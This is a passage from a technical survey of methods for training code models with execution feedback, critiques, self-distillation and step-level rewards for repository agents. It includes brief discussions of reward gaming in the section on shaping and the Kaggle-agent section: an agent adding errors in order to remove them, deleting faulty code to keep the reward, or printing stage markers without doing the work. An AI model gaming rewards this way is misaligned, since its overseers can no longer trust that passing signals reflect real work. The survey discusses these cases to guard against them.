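where J is the average reward and π with the subscript T is the teacher. The logarithm is large for outputs that the policy produces more often than the teacher would. The step increases the average reward only if those outputs tend to have low rewards. In the three-answer example, the middle answer breaks this condition because its reward of 0.5 is above the policy's average.

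Their alternative, DistIL, replaces SDPO's KL term with a forward cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \sum_v \pi_T(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The push on a token's score is now the teacher's probability for that token minus the policy's. In the median example, the push is −0.45 for `return`, +0.40 for `if` and +0.05 for all other tokens combined. SDPO gave the other tokens about as much push as `if`, whereas this update follows the teacher's probabilities. In the three-answer example, moving the policy a tenth of the way towards the teacher raises the average reward from 0.25 to about 0.27.

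Agrawal and colleagues prove that a small enough step of this kind always helps if the teacher is better on average. They assume that the model can represent the required change and that the partial programs it encounters stay the same during the step. The second assumption is only approximately true, because an updated model starts its programs differently.

They identify a second weakness in SDPO. Its update at each position treats everything before that position as fixed. Suppose a program's first line commits it to a method that will be too slow, but the teacher's predictions differ from the policy's only twenty lines later. SDPO then corrects the later lines but doesn't push the policy to change the first. In a two-step example built to isolate this problem, the local update gets stuck at an average reward of 1/3, while the full gradient reaches 2/5. DistIL adds a term that makes a token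 less probable if it tends to lead to large differences between the teacher and the policy later. Hübotter and colleagues had tried a full-gradient version of their own loss and found no measurable gain, so the problem may matter less in practice than in the example.

On LiveCodeBench v6, DistIL scored 48.2%, SDPO 46.7% and GRPO 40.5%. Agrawal and colleagues followed SDPO's set-up, using public tests for training and private tests for evaluation. They give no spread between repeated runs for these scores, and DistIL's 1.5-point lead over SDPO is small. SDPO's 6-point lead over GRPO suggests that its updates usually improve the model on this benchmark, though nothing guarantees that they will. DistIL's lead over SDPO was larger on science questions, where Qwen3-8B scored 76.1% with DistIL and 73.0% with SDPO.

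### Groups with no correct attempt

When no attempt succeeds, the teacher has only the error output to go on. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) created this situation by allowing one attempt per problem instead of eight, which leaves no sibling attempts. SDPO's accuracy degraded substantially, which shows that raw feedback can be a poor substitute for correct siblings. However, the experiment used FINER, a task of tagging items in financial filings rather than writing code, and success was not rare, since the untrained model already got 39% right.

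In their coding experiments, the model did start out solving almost no problems. In Manufactoria, the model uses a small special-purpose language to write programs that accept or reject a tape of coloured symbols. In the other two tasks, it writes Python simulations of bouncing objects. The table shows the percentage of held-out problems solved, averaged over four attempts.

| Task | Untrained | SDPO | RESD |
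|---|---|---|---|
| Manufactoria | 0.4 | 1.0 | 35.8 |
| Bouncing objects, easy | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| Bouncing objects, medium | 1.0 | 2.0 | 7.3 |
| FINER (not code) | 39.3 | 40.9 | 53.7 |

On the coding tasks, raw feedback did no harm but barely helped. SDPO raised the share of tests passed on Manufactoria from 25% to 38%, so the model learned something, but not enough to finish a program.

Zhang and colleagues' method, RESD, adds an interpretation of the feedback. After a failure, the model writes a short diagnosis, called a reflection, and adds any general lesson to a playbook that carries over to later problems. It also labels existing lessons as helpful or harmful, and the system removes those with at least as many harmful labels as helpful ones. The teacher's prompt then includes the error output, the reflection, the playbook and, if the model has solved the problem before, the stored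 solution.

One Manufactoria problem required a program that accepts any tape containing the sequence BRBR. The first program referred to a state that did not exist, so it passed no tests, and the lesson recorded in the reflection was that a program must declare every state it uses. The second passed 84% of the tests but rejected tapes that began with another colour, so the next lesson was to skip such symbols. The third passed 96% but looped forever when the tape ran out. The playbook then gained a separate rule for empty tapes, and the fourth program passed every test.

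Removing the reflections cut the share of Manufactoria tests passed from 77% to 51%. Removing the playbook or the stored solutions cut it to about 60%.

RESD also improved faster than GRPO at first, even though it made only one attempt per problem while GRPO made eight. RESD also generates text for reflections and lessons, so the difference in computation is less than eightfold. On the easier bouncing task, RESD's scores fell after about 60 steps. Zhang and colleagues suggest using RESD to get the first successes and then switching to GRPO.

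### Switching between self-distillation and GRPO

*I-SDPO*, by a separate team (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), makes a similar switch problem by problem. If every attempt in a group fails, I-SDPO uses self-distillation. If at least one passes, it uses GRPO for the whole group, so GRPO can still compare the successes with the failures. With 16 attempts and a success rate of 1%, self-distillation handles 85% of groups. At a success rate of 10% it handles 19%, and at 30% only 0.3%.

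The argument for phasing out the teacher is that it is biased. It may favor one style of solution when the reward accepts several, and it shares the policy's mistakes. In a simplified model where both losses are quadratic, giving the teacher a constant weight λ alongside the reward leaves the policy a fraction λ/(1+λ) of the way from the best policy to the one that minimizes the teacher loss, or halfway if the weights are equal. I-SDPO avoids this by reducing the teacher's weight as the policy improves.

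I-SDPO averaged 70.3% on questions in four scientific subjects, compared with 65.7% for SDPO and 56.7% for GRPO. The lead over GRPO probably exaggerates the benefit, because Hübotter and colleagues' GRPO runs averaged 71% on the same four subjects with the same base model, Qwen3-8B. However, the training lengths differed, and the questions may have too.

The I-SDPO experiments included no coding tasks, and the teacher's prompt contained a reference solution instead of error output. For a programming problem without a reference solution, I-SDPO would have to use error output alone in the groups where every attempt had failed. Error output alone was the least effective kind of feedback in the experiments on LiveCodeBench and Manufactoria.

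### A null result on GPU kernels

In *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, Barnes (2026) tested whether execution feedback adds anything to self-distillation when the goal is fast code. Barnes adapted a 120-billion-parameter model to five KernelBench tasks at test time, in three runs with different random seeds. The score was the share of generated kernels that were both correct and faster than the reference.

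In one version, the teacher's prompt included the compile status, the test result, the speed, any error traces and a correct kernel if the batch contained one. The other version, which Barnes calls prompt-only, left out the execution feedback. The version with feedback averaged 26.3%, and the prompt-only version averaged 30.4%. The version with feedback scored lower in all three runs, by 3 to 5 points, although each version's scores varied by 15 points or more between runs.

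Barnes suggests that a continuous measure of speed is informative enough to make a written report redundant. Another possibility is that there were few errors to report, since the model was writing correct kernels 98.4% of the time by the end of its earlier training. An error trace also doesn't show how to make a working kernel faster.

Self-distillation also did little in this experiment. For the one seed with a published starting score, the model began at 37.5% and ended at 35.6% with feedback and 38.8% without it. This is reason to doubt that SDPO helps with performance tuning over a few updates, but it is weak evidence about whether SDPO helps with programs that fail their tests.

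### Training the model to predict execution

SDPO, DistIL and RESD all depend on the model's ability to interpret a report. *CodeRL+* (2025), a separate system from the 2022 CodeRL, does not, because it uses execution output as the training target. It runs the model's own failed programs and asks the model to predict the final value of each variable on a given input. The reward is the share of values the model predicts correctly. These prediction tasks make up 40% of each batch, and the rest are ordinary programming problems with a binary reward.

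Suppose the buggy median function stored its answer in a variable called `result` before returning it. For the input [1,2,3,4], the correct predictions are [1,2,3,4] for both `values` and `ordered`, and 3 for `result`. A model that assumes the function works would predict 2.5 for `result` and earn a reward of 2/3. To earn the full reward, it has to follow the code as written, including the bug.

The next table gives the average pass@1 on HumanEval, LeetCode problems and LiveCodeBench.

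| Model | Untrained | GRPO | CodeRL+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 57.8 | 60.9 | 63.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 33.5 | 33.5 | 43.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9 | 30.9 | 42.1 |

The weaker models gained most, the opposite of the pattern with SDPO. This is probably because the correct answers come from running the program, so a weak model gets the same accurate target as a strong one. Song and colleagues' method of predicting critiques lacks this advantage, because a critique can be wrong. GRPO also did unusually badly with the weaker models. For example, it lowered Llama's HumanEval score from 68.9% to 59.8%, while CodeRL+ raised it to 70.7%, so some of the 10-point lead comes from avoiding a decline.

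The 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.8 points higher than it did with GRPO, based on one answer per problem. The gain was much larger for predicting what a given function returns (85.0%, compared with 66.0% for GRPO), but that is close to the task the model had practised.

Scores fell with each of three changes to the design: using a random selection of the model's programs for the prediction tasks instead of failed ones, taking the tasks from a set prepared before training, and having the model predict only the program's output and not its variables. With the random selection, the model earned high prediction rewards during training, which suggests that many of those programs were too easy to teach it much.

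## Written critiques as a training signal

A written critique adds a cause and a suggested fix to the test results. But a person or a model has to write it, and the writer may invent a fault or suggest a change that breaks working code.

### Feedback written by people

For *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) paid annotators to explain the mistakes of CodeGen-Mono, a model with 6.1 billion parameters. They chose tasks that the model had failed in all 30 attempts, drawing from MBPP, a set of 974 short Python tasks. In one example, the program should have added the three smallest positive numbers in a list but added the three smallest numbers of any sign. The annotator pointed out that it had to ignore zero and negative numbers.

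A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 44 examples of repair, used each comment to fix the program. The original model then trained on 78 repairs that passed the tests, with only the task description in its prompt. Its pass@1 on 100 other tasks rose from 26% to 36%. Training instead on the annotators' own repairs gave 33%, and training on MBPP's reference programs gave 22%, below the starting 26%. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from a corrected version of its own program because the text is closer to what it would write.

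Each annotation, which included a comment and a handwritten repair for comparison, took 27 minutes on average and cost $23. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, was a poor substitute. When it wrote both the comments and the repairs, pass@1 ended at 19% or 25%, depending on the number of examples in its prompt. In a sample of 50 of its comments, 14% listed nothing to fix in a program that had failed, and 8% were unrelated to the program. The comparison changed the repairer as well as the commenter, so bad comments may not explain the whole gap.

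### A critic that finds and invents bugs

A year later, models could review code better than many paid reviewers. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained from a GPT-4 model. To get programs with known faults, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. It also asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three tries. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered program. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used PPO to train the critic to score well on it.

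CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors working alone, who spent about 50 minutes on a typical program. Raters preferred model-written critiques of ChatGPT's own mistakes to human-written ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did.

Finding and inventing bugs tend to go together, because a critique with more claims is more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include a false one. OpenAI made the trade-off adjustable with a search over 28 candidate critiques. The search picks the candidate with the highest value of

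$$\text{reward-model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised}$$

so a larger λ finds more bugs and raises more false alarms. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts found about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer inventions.

McAleese and colleagues do not know which λ would be best for training a coding model. To find out, they would have had to collect new human ratings and train a new model for each setting, which was too expensive. They assume better reviews lead to better training data, but note that a critic could introduce consistent errors of its own.

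### Learning from the revision or from the critique

Song and colleagues trained a model with written critiques, though not on coding tasks. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters attempts a logic puzzle, a competition mathematics problem or a piece of creative writing. A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters then writes a critique of up to 200 words, and the Llama model tries again. The critic is not available after training, so the score on the first attempt is the one that matters. Both methods add a term to ordinary reinforcement learning on the two attempts.

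The first method, revision training, treats the revised answer as if the model had written it in response to the bare problem. For a problem x with N first attempts y and revised answers y′, the update from revision i is

$$\left(r(y'_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r(y_j)\right)\nabla \log \pi(y'_i \mid x)$$

where r is the reward. The critique is absent from the formula and matters only because it helped the model write y′.

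The sum in the formula runs over first attempts because a baseline taken from the revisions would cancel the reward whenever every revision succeeds. If two of eight first attempts at a puzzle are correct and all eight revisions are correct, each revision gets an advantage of +0.75 instead of zero. This advantage shrinks as the first attempts improve and reaches zero once the model solves the puzzle every time without the critic. In the experiments, this baseline clearly beat the usual one. Fine-tuning on only the correct revisions, with no baseline, did worse than either.

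Strictly speaking, the update also needs a correction, because the model wrote y′ with the critique in view and might rarely write it without one. The correction is the ratio of the answer's probability without the critique to its probability with it. On one set of competition problems, the logarithm of the ratio between these two probabilities averaged 142 over a whole answer, or a factor of more than 10^61. Ratios this extreme make training unstable even when capped, so Song and colleagues leave the correction out and accept some bias.

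The second method, critique prediction, gives the model the problem and its own attempt and trains it to write the critic's comment c. It adds the loss

$$-\log \pi(c \mid x, y)$$

with a weight of 0.2. Every token of the critique is a training target, so the model can learn from a problem even when all its attempts fail. Nothing in this loss directly rewards a better answer. According to the idealised analysis by Song and colleagues, it helps by changing parts of the model's internal representation that rare rewards barely affect.

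### Large gains on puzzles, smaller ones in mathematics

The table gives the percentage of first attempts that were correct after training. For MATH500, a set of competition problems, the name in brackets is the training set.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Revision training | Critique prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
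| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |

Ordinary two-attempt training mostly taught the model to use critiques rather than to solve puzzles without them. In Knights and Knaves, the solver works out who is lying from what the characters say. After two-attempt GRPO, the model got 63.6% of these puzzles right on its second attempt but only 35.2% on its first, slightly fewer than with single-attempt training. The exception was Binary Matrix, which asks for each cell's distance to the nearest zero. Two-attempt training alone raised first-attempt accuracy on that puzzle to 95.0%. Practice at revision can therefore improve first attempts, as it also seemed to in RefineRL, but it did so on only one of the three puzzles.

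The gains in mathematics are much smaller, at 2 to 8 points over single-attempt GRPO on MATH500. On AIME24, a harder competition with only thirty questions, the best score rose from 5.8% to 8.8%. Robert and Qader (2026) warn in *One Symptom, Three Levers* that two runs of the same model on such a test can differ by as much as fifteen points. Song and colleagues averaged scores over 32 answers per question, which removes much of that noise but not the variation between training runs. The puzzle gains are too large to be noise, though the same generators produced the training and test puzzles.

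To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each one with a sentence stating only whether the model's answer was correct. Revision training did worse with this feedback on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500. Two-attempt GRPO also did worse overall, except on first attempts at Knights and Knaves, where critiques had not helped.

A second chance alone is not enough to explain the gains, but the experiment does not separate explaining a mistake from giving away the answer. In one published example, the model answers that a maze is impossible, and the critique lists every cell on the way to the exit. In another, the critique corrects an addition by giving the right total, which is the answer to the problem. The critic is 29 times the size of the learner, so part of the improvement may be distillation from a stronger model. A critic no stronger than the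 learner would make a more informative test.

*Critique-GRPO* (2025) combined similar elements earlier, training on first attempts and critique-guided revisions at the same time. It outperformed fine-tuning and reward-only reinforcement learning on eight reasoning tasks.

### Rewarding a critic when the repair works

A direct way to grade a critique of code is to give it to a coder and test the revised program. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CTRL, a method based on this idea. The coder is Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters and fixed weights, and the critic starts as a copy of it. When in use, the critic sees the problem and the program but no test results, and writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict.

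The critic is trained in two stages. In the first, it writes critiques with the help of a hint based on the test results, such as the error message and the failing case, and then learns to write the same critiques without the hint. In the second, it writes a group of critiques of one program, the coder makes one revision from each, and a critique gets a reward of 1 if its revision passes every test. GRPO then reinforces the critiques that score above the group's average. The reward is noisy because it also depends on the coder, which may fail to make the repair after a correct critique or may find the bug on its own after a useless one.

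The next table gives results on CodeContests. The last two columns give the percentage of all problems for which a revision fixed or broke the program.

| Feedback to the coder | Solved | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | – | – |
| Raw test results | 9.0 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Untrained critic with test results | 11.8 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Untrained critic without them | 8.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| CTRL, first stage only | 8.4 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
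| CTRL | 11.8 | 4.7 | 0.8 |
| CTRL, three rounds | 15.2 | 8.1 | 0.8 |

Raw test results raised the coder's score by about 1 percentage point. When a critic explained the same results, the gain was about 4 points, or six or seven of the 165 test problems. This is the most direct evidence here that a critique of code helps more than the error output it is based on, even though it adds no new facts about the program. The fully trained critic did equally well without seeing any test results.

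The "Broken" column also shows the harm done by invented bugs. After the first stage, the critic's feedback led the coder to break more than a third of the programs that had been correct. Rewarding successful repairs cut that to about a tenth, since the critic now loses reward for reporting bugs in correct code.

The critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger coder than the one it had trained with, raising its CodeContests score from 20.6% to 23.0%. But on LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did better with the untrained critic (35.4%) than with the trained one (33.4%). On the same benchmark, 16.6% of programs revised with CTRL's advice timed out, compared with 10.5% of Qwen's first attempts. Size also mattered in a separate comparison without any training, where critiques from a 7-billion-parameter model either did not help coders or made them worse, even though the critic could read the test results.

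Xie and colleagues did not use their critic to train the coder, so the coder does better only while the critic is available. RESD comes closer to testing critiques as a training signal for code. Its model diagnoses its own failed programs, and it learned less without those diagnoses.

### Whether a teacher can find the error by scoring

SDPO's teacher writes no critique and only re-scores the attempt, so the method works best if the probabilities change where the attempt went wrong. In October 2026, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues checked whether they do in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*. They used Knights and Knaves puzzles and competition mathematics, not code, and their teacher read a reference solution instead of error output.

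They had a language model mark the mistakes in wrong answers and kept the marks that two other models accepted. In the 20 tokens after the first mistake, they measured how far the teacher's predictions shifted and how much the probability of the model's own tokens changed. To allow for ordinary variation, they compared both figures with those after sound sentences in the same answer:

$$Z = \frac{\text{mean after the mistake} - \text{mean after sound sentences}}{\text{standard deviation after sound sentences}}$$

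A teacher that finds the mistake should have a positive Z for the shift and a negative Z for the probability. These results are for Qwen3-1.7B, which served as both learner and teacher.

| Teacher reads | Puzzles: shift | Puzzles: probability | Hard maths: shift | Hard maths: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | −0.17 | +0.11 | +0.07 | +0.17 |
| Its own critique | +0.16 | −0.07 | +0.18 | −0.07 |
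| GPT-5.2's critique | +0.75 | −0.62 | +0.78 | −0.54 |

When the teacher was given the reference solution, its signal was hardly stronger at mistakes than elsewhere. Its average signal over an entire answer also did not separate correct from incorrect answers to the same problem. The critics had no extra information, since they had read the same solution. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding a mistake requires comparing two long derivations step by step, which a model can do while writing a critique but not while assigning probabilities to a text it has been given. This explanation fits less well with the result for Olmo-3-32B on the puzzles, where the reference solution lowered the probability of the wrong tokens about as much as GPT-5.2's critique did.

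Each critique contains a quotation from the faulty passage and a reason. The quotation mainly determines where the teacher reacts, and the reason determines whether the teacher moves away from the mistake. The critics were unreliable. GPT-5.2 quoted something within five sentences of a real mistake in 57% to 67% of the answers, and Qwen3-1.7B did so in only about 20%.

The results of the training runs are more mixed. Maniparambil and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B on 320 puzzles with four to eight characters and tested it on puzzles with nine to eleven.

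| Training | Larger puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.9 |
| GRPO with critiques | 56.4 |
| Self-distillation from the reference solution | 56.7 |
| The same, with critiques by GPT-5 mini | 60.6 |
| The same, with the model's own critiques | 59.3 |

Self-distillation from the reference solution, whose signal had looked uninformative, helped as much as critiques did. In the version tested, the verifier still decides whether to reinforce an answer and the teacher only adjusts the strength for each token, so the teacher may be useful even if it doesn't locate mistakes. Critiques then added another 3 to 4 points on the larger puzzles and took little extra time. The model spent 6% of its training time writing its own critiques, while calling an outside critic took about a fifth.

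How far this applies to code depends on the feedback. A stack trace often includes the line that crashed, so the teacher has less to search for than with a failing case, which gives no location. In the invented median function example, the teacher read the failing case [1,2,3,4] and lowered the probability of `return` in the right place, but a small model may not be able to do this.

### Putting the lessons in the prompt

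Feedback can also improve a system without changing its weights. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses feedback to rewrite the instructions in the prompt. (This is a different team from the one behind DistIL.) GEPA repeats the following steps.

1. It runs the current prompt on a few training tasks and collects the model's reasoning, the scores and any text from the evaluation, such as compiler errors.
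2. A language model reads all this, works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt.
3. If the new prompt scores higher on the same tasks, GEPA tests it on a validation set and adds it to a pool.
4. GEPA picks the next prompt to revise from those that are the best in the pool on at least one validation task.

Picking from several prompts in the last step keeps the search from getting stuck on one early success. With Qwen3-8B, GEPA improved the average score over four tasks by 12.4 points this way, compared with 6.0 points when it always revised the best prompt so far.

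For the median task, the failing case might lead to an instruction to average the two middle elements of an even-length list, which helps only with medians. An instruction to check even, odd and empty inputs separately would help with many programs, and GEPA's validation step favours broader rules like this.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks, none of which involved code. GRPO always had 24,000 rollouts.

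| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (fact checking) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (privacy) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

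GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five tasks. GRPO led on AIME-2025 by 6 points, or about two of the thirty questions. The paper's headline figure of "up to 35x fewer rollouts" comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts, but the comparison is with a GRPO run that ended below its starting score. Over the complete runs, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO.

Two features of the comparison favour GEPA. A budget of 24,000 rollouts is small for reinforcement learning (DeepSeek-R1-Zero had more than 200 times as many), and GRPO's score on HotpotQA had barely changed when the budget ran out. The original prompts also left a lot to improve. The prompt for one HotpotQA step was a single sentence that named its inputs and output, and GEPA replaced it with detailed advice on what to search for next. GRPO had to make up for the missing instructions by changing the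 model's weights.

The experiments on code used GEPA to search for good solutions to a fixed set of tasks, so they do not measure performance on new tasks. On 35 GPU-kernel tasks from KernelBench, the share of GPT-4o's kernels that ran faster than the standard PyTorch version rose from almost zero to more than 20%. GPT-4o's kernels for one type of AMD chip used an average of 4.3% of the chip's vector capacity after up to ten rounds of ordinary revision, and 30.5% with GEPA. When a single prompt from that search was used for all the tasks, the average was 26.9%.

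Song and colleagues compared their training methods with their own implementation of Feedback Descent, a related prompt-rewriting method. On Knights and Knaves, Feedback Descent left the Llama model at 5.5%, no better than the untrained 5.8%. On MATH500 it gained 4 or 5 points, less than GRPO did. In creative writing it scored 8.3 out of 10, ahead of GRPO's 6.8 and close to revision training's 8.8. A prompt can describe what a good story needs, but instructions did not enable this model to solve long logic puzzles. One practical advantage of prompts over weights is that they can be reused with other models. The prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average on the six tasks by 9 points.

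## Feedback during long repository tasks

In most of the experiments so far, an attempt was a single program. An agent that repairs a real repository may take dozens of actions before it has anything to submit. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one training run in which the average attempt took 47 turns. Much of that work goes into finding the code to change. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) collected 1,510 C and C++ build failures for *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*. The median repository had 1,339 source files, and the median repair changed three lines in one file.

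The agent can read search results, compiler errors and test output throughout the task, but it usually receives a reward only once, from a test suite at the end.

### Where a 40-step repair loses credit

Suppose the median function belongs to a statistics package. Three target tests fail, two with even-length lists and one with an empty list, and 40 other tests pass and should keep passing. An agent works on the bug for 40 steps. At step 5, a search lists the file that contains the function, and at step 9 the agent opens it. At step 18 it changes the function to average the two middle elements of even-length lists, which makes two of the target tests pass. At step 26 it rewrites a sorting helper that other code also uses, which breaks four of the 40 passing tests. It spends the remaining steps rereading files and rerunning the same tests, then submits.

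This failed attempt receives a reward of 0. If one of 16 attempts at the task succeeded, and the baseline is the average reward of the other 15, every step of this attempt has an advantage of −1/15, or −0.067. Training therefore discourages opening the right file and fixing the function as much as it discourages breaking the helper. In a successful attempt, training reinforces every unnecessary step along with the repair.

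### Rewarding changes in diagnostics

A language server is the program that lets a code editor underline errors and jump to definitions. Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, proposes using its output as a reward after every step. Let D be the number of reported problems (diagnostics), S a score for whether an edit is safe to apply, and A the tool's confidence that it has found the code the agent meant. The state after step t has the potential

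$$\Phi_t = -w_D D_t + w_S S_t + w_A A_t$$

and the step earns

$$r_t = \gamma\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1} - w_E E_t$$

where the w's are weights, γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less if it is below 1, and E is 1 if the tool returned an error. In Zhang's example, γ is 1 and the four weights are 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. Renaming a function cuts the diagnostics from five to two, raises S from 0 to 1 and raises A from 0.70 to 0.94, so the step earns 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.024 = 1.924. An edit that changes none of these and ends in a conflict earns −0.5.

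A reward for every error removed would encourage an agent to add errors and remove them again. If the reward is instead the difference in potential, adding three errors gives a reward of -1.5 and removing them gives +1.5, so the agent gains nothing overall.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that adding a reward of the form γΦ_t − Φ_{t−1} leaves the best policy unchanged. The intermediate potentials cancel when summed over an attempt of T steps:

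$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}(\gamma\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}) = \gamma^T\Phi_T - \Phi_0$$

All attempts at a task start from the same state, so they share the same starting potential, Φ₀. If the potential after the final step counts as zero, the total shaping reward is −Φ₀ whatever the agent did, and the task reward alone determines which policy is best. Shaping changes only the timing of the agent's reward, which may help it learn faster.

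The theorem requires the potential to depend only on the current state, the shaping to use the same γ as the rest of training, and the final potential to be zero. If the final potential isn't zero, an agent can delete the code containing the errors and keep the reward for reducing the error count. At the example weights, removing three errors this way earns 1.5, more than the reward of 1 for passing every test. The theorem also doesn't cover the penalty for tool errors, which Zhang notes may change the best policy. Even when all the conditions hold, a training run of limited length may not reach the best policy.

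Zhang provides a working tool and proofs but no training results. Diagnostics would also miss many bugs. The median function contains no type error, so fixing it might not change D.

### Rewarding progress through the tests

Cui and colleagues apply the same idea to test results, and they did train models with it. Part of their potential is the share of relevant files the agent has found. A file counts 0.2 once its path appears in a search and 1 once the agent has seen its contents. The rest is

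$$\Phi^{\text{tests}} = p - 0.1\,[b > 0] - 0.5\,b$$

where p is the share of target tests fixed, b is the share of previously passing tests now broken, and the bracket is 1 if any are broken. The file part has a weight of 0.05 and the test part a weight of 0.2. Each step gets the change in the weighted sum. It also gets a fifth of the later changes, discounted by 0.9 per step, because a good edit usually depends on an earlier search. SWE-MILE adds this credit to the advantage from the final pass-fail reward. For the 40-step repair, with one relevant file, the advantages are:

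| Step | Event | Final reward only | With step credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Search lists the file | −0.067 | −0.045 |
| 9 | Agent opens the file | −0.067 | −0.017 |
| 18 | Edit fixes two target tests | −0.067 | +0.064 |
| 26 | Edit breaks four other tests | −0.067 | −0.097 |
| 27–40 | Nothing changes | −0.067 | −0.067 |

The 1999 guarantee does not cover this version, which keeps the final potential and assigns most of each change to a single step. But the weights are small, so passing all the tests still matters most.

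To get the test results, the system replays the agent's edits in a second sandbox and runs the tests there while the agent keeps working. This added about 2 seconds to attempts whose text took more than 5 minutes to generate.

Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,952 Python tasks and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues, and on 731 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro. The table gives the percentage solved and the average number of turns. SWE-TRACE, a rival method, scores the agent's work against a written rubric.

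| Training | Verified: solved | Turns | Pro: solved | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 80 | 30.8 | 86 |
| GRPO | 58.2 | 114 | 33.9 | 112 |
| SWE-TRACE | 60.5 | 117 | 36.6 | 121 |
| SWE-MILE without step credit | 59.4 | 116 | 34.7 | 116 |
| SWE-MILE | 63.8 | 82 | 39.3 | 78 |

Step credit raised scores by about 4.5 points on each benchmark and cut the number of turns by about 30%. The test part contributed more than the file part. Removing the test part lowered scores by 3.1 and 3.5 points, while removing the file part lowered them by 1.8 and 1.3.

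This reward needs more than a test suite, because the list of relevant files comes from the reference repair or from dataset annotations. The scores come from the best checkpoint in each run, without any measure of spread across repeated runs. None of the main comparisons used a pass-rate reward at the end, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from partial credit itself and how much from attaching it to the right step.

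### Trying a different action

A potential requires someone to decide in advance what counts as progress. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, instead estimate a step's value by replacing it. After an attempt ends, their system picks up to four steps at which the model was uncertain, with a preference for edits. It restores the repository and conversation to each of those points, samples a different action and lets the agent continue to the end. The advantage of the original step is

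$$A_t = R(\text{actual attempt}) - R(\text{alternative attempt})$$

and all other steps keep their usual advantage. If an alternative to step 26 left the sorting helper alone and went on to pass every test, the original edit would get 0 − 1 = −1. If the alternative also failed, the edit would get 0. One alternative is a noisy measure, because the later steps may succeed or fail for unrelated reasons.

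A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified. GRPO reached 36.7% with the same 40 hours on the same eight GPUs, so the gain holds even when the compute used for replays is counted.

The extra attempts could also have helped simply by producing more successes to learn from. In a shorter comparison, Li, Wang and colleagues used them only to replace failed attempts with better ones, which gave 34.4%, compared with 36.2% for scoring steps and 33.3% for plain GRPO. In a single-seed test, the benefit disappeared when the overhead of restoring and replaying was four times as high, so the method depends on low-overhead snapshots.

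### Partial credit for stages reached

Another option is to modify the agent's code so that its output shows how far the program ran. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2025) does this for Kaggle competitions, where a program has to import libraries, load data, and build, train and apply a model. Before each run, a frozen copy of the original model inserts print statements that mark these stages. A failed program receives a reward of −10, plus 0.1 for each expected statement in its output. A valid submission receives its competition score, generally between −1 and 1.

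A program that crashes while loading data thus gets −9.9, and one that completes all five stages but cannot save its predictions gets −9.5. Any valid submission scores at least 8 points more than either. The model therefore has less incentive to settle for code that merely runs than in the Lua experiments of Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues, where such code received a fifth of the full reward. The model being trained must not insert the statements itself, since it could learn to print "loaded data" without loading any.

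Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 12 competitions. On eight of them, its best score in 128 samples beat those of much larger models that ran for at least a day without training. The method also gave extra weight to slow programs, so partial credit was not the only cause of these results. The agent wrote each program in one go, so the results don't show how well the approach works over dozens of steps.

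### Learned scorers and checklists

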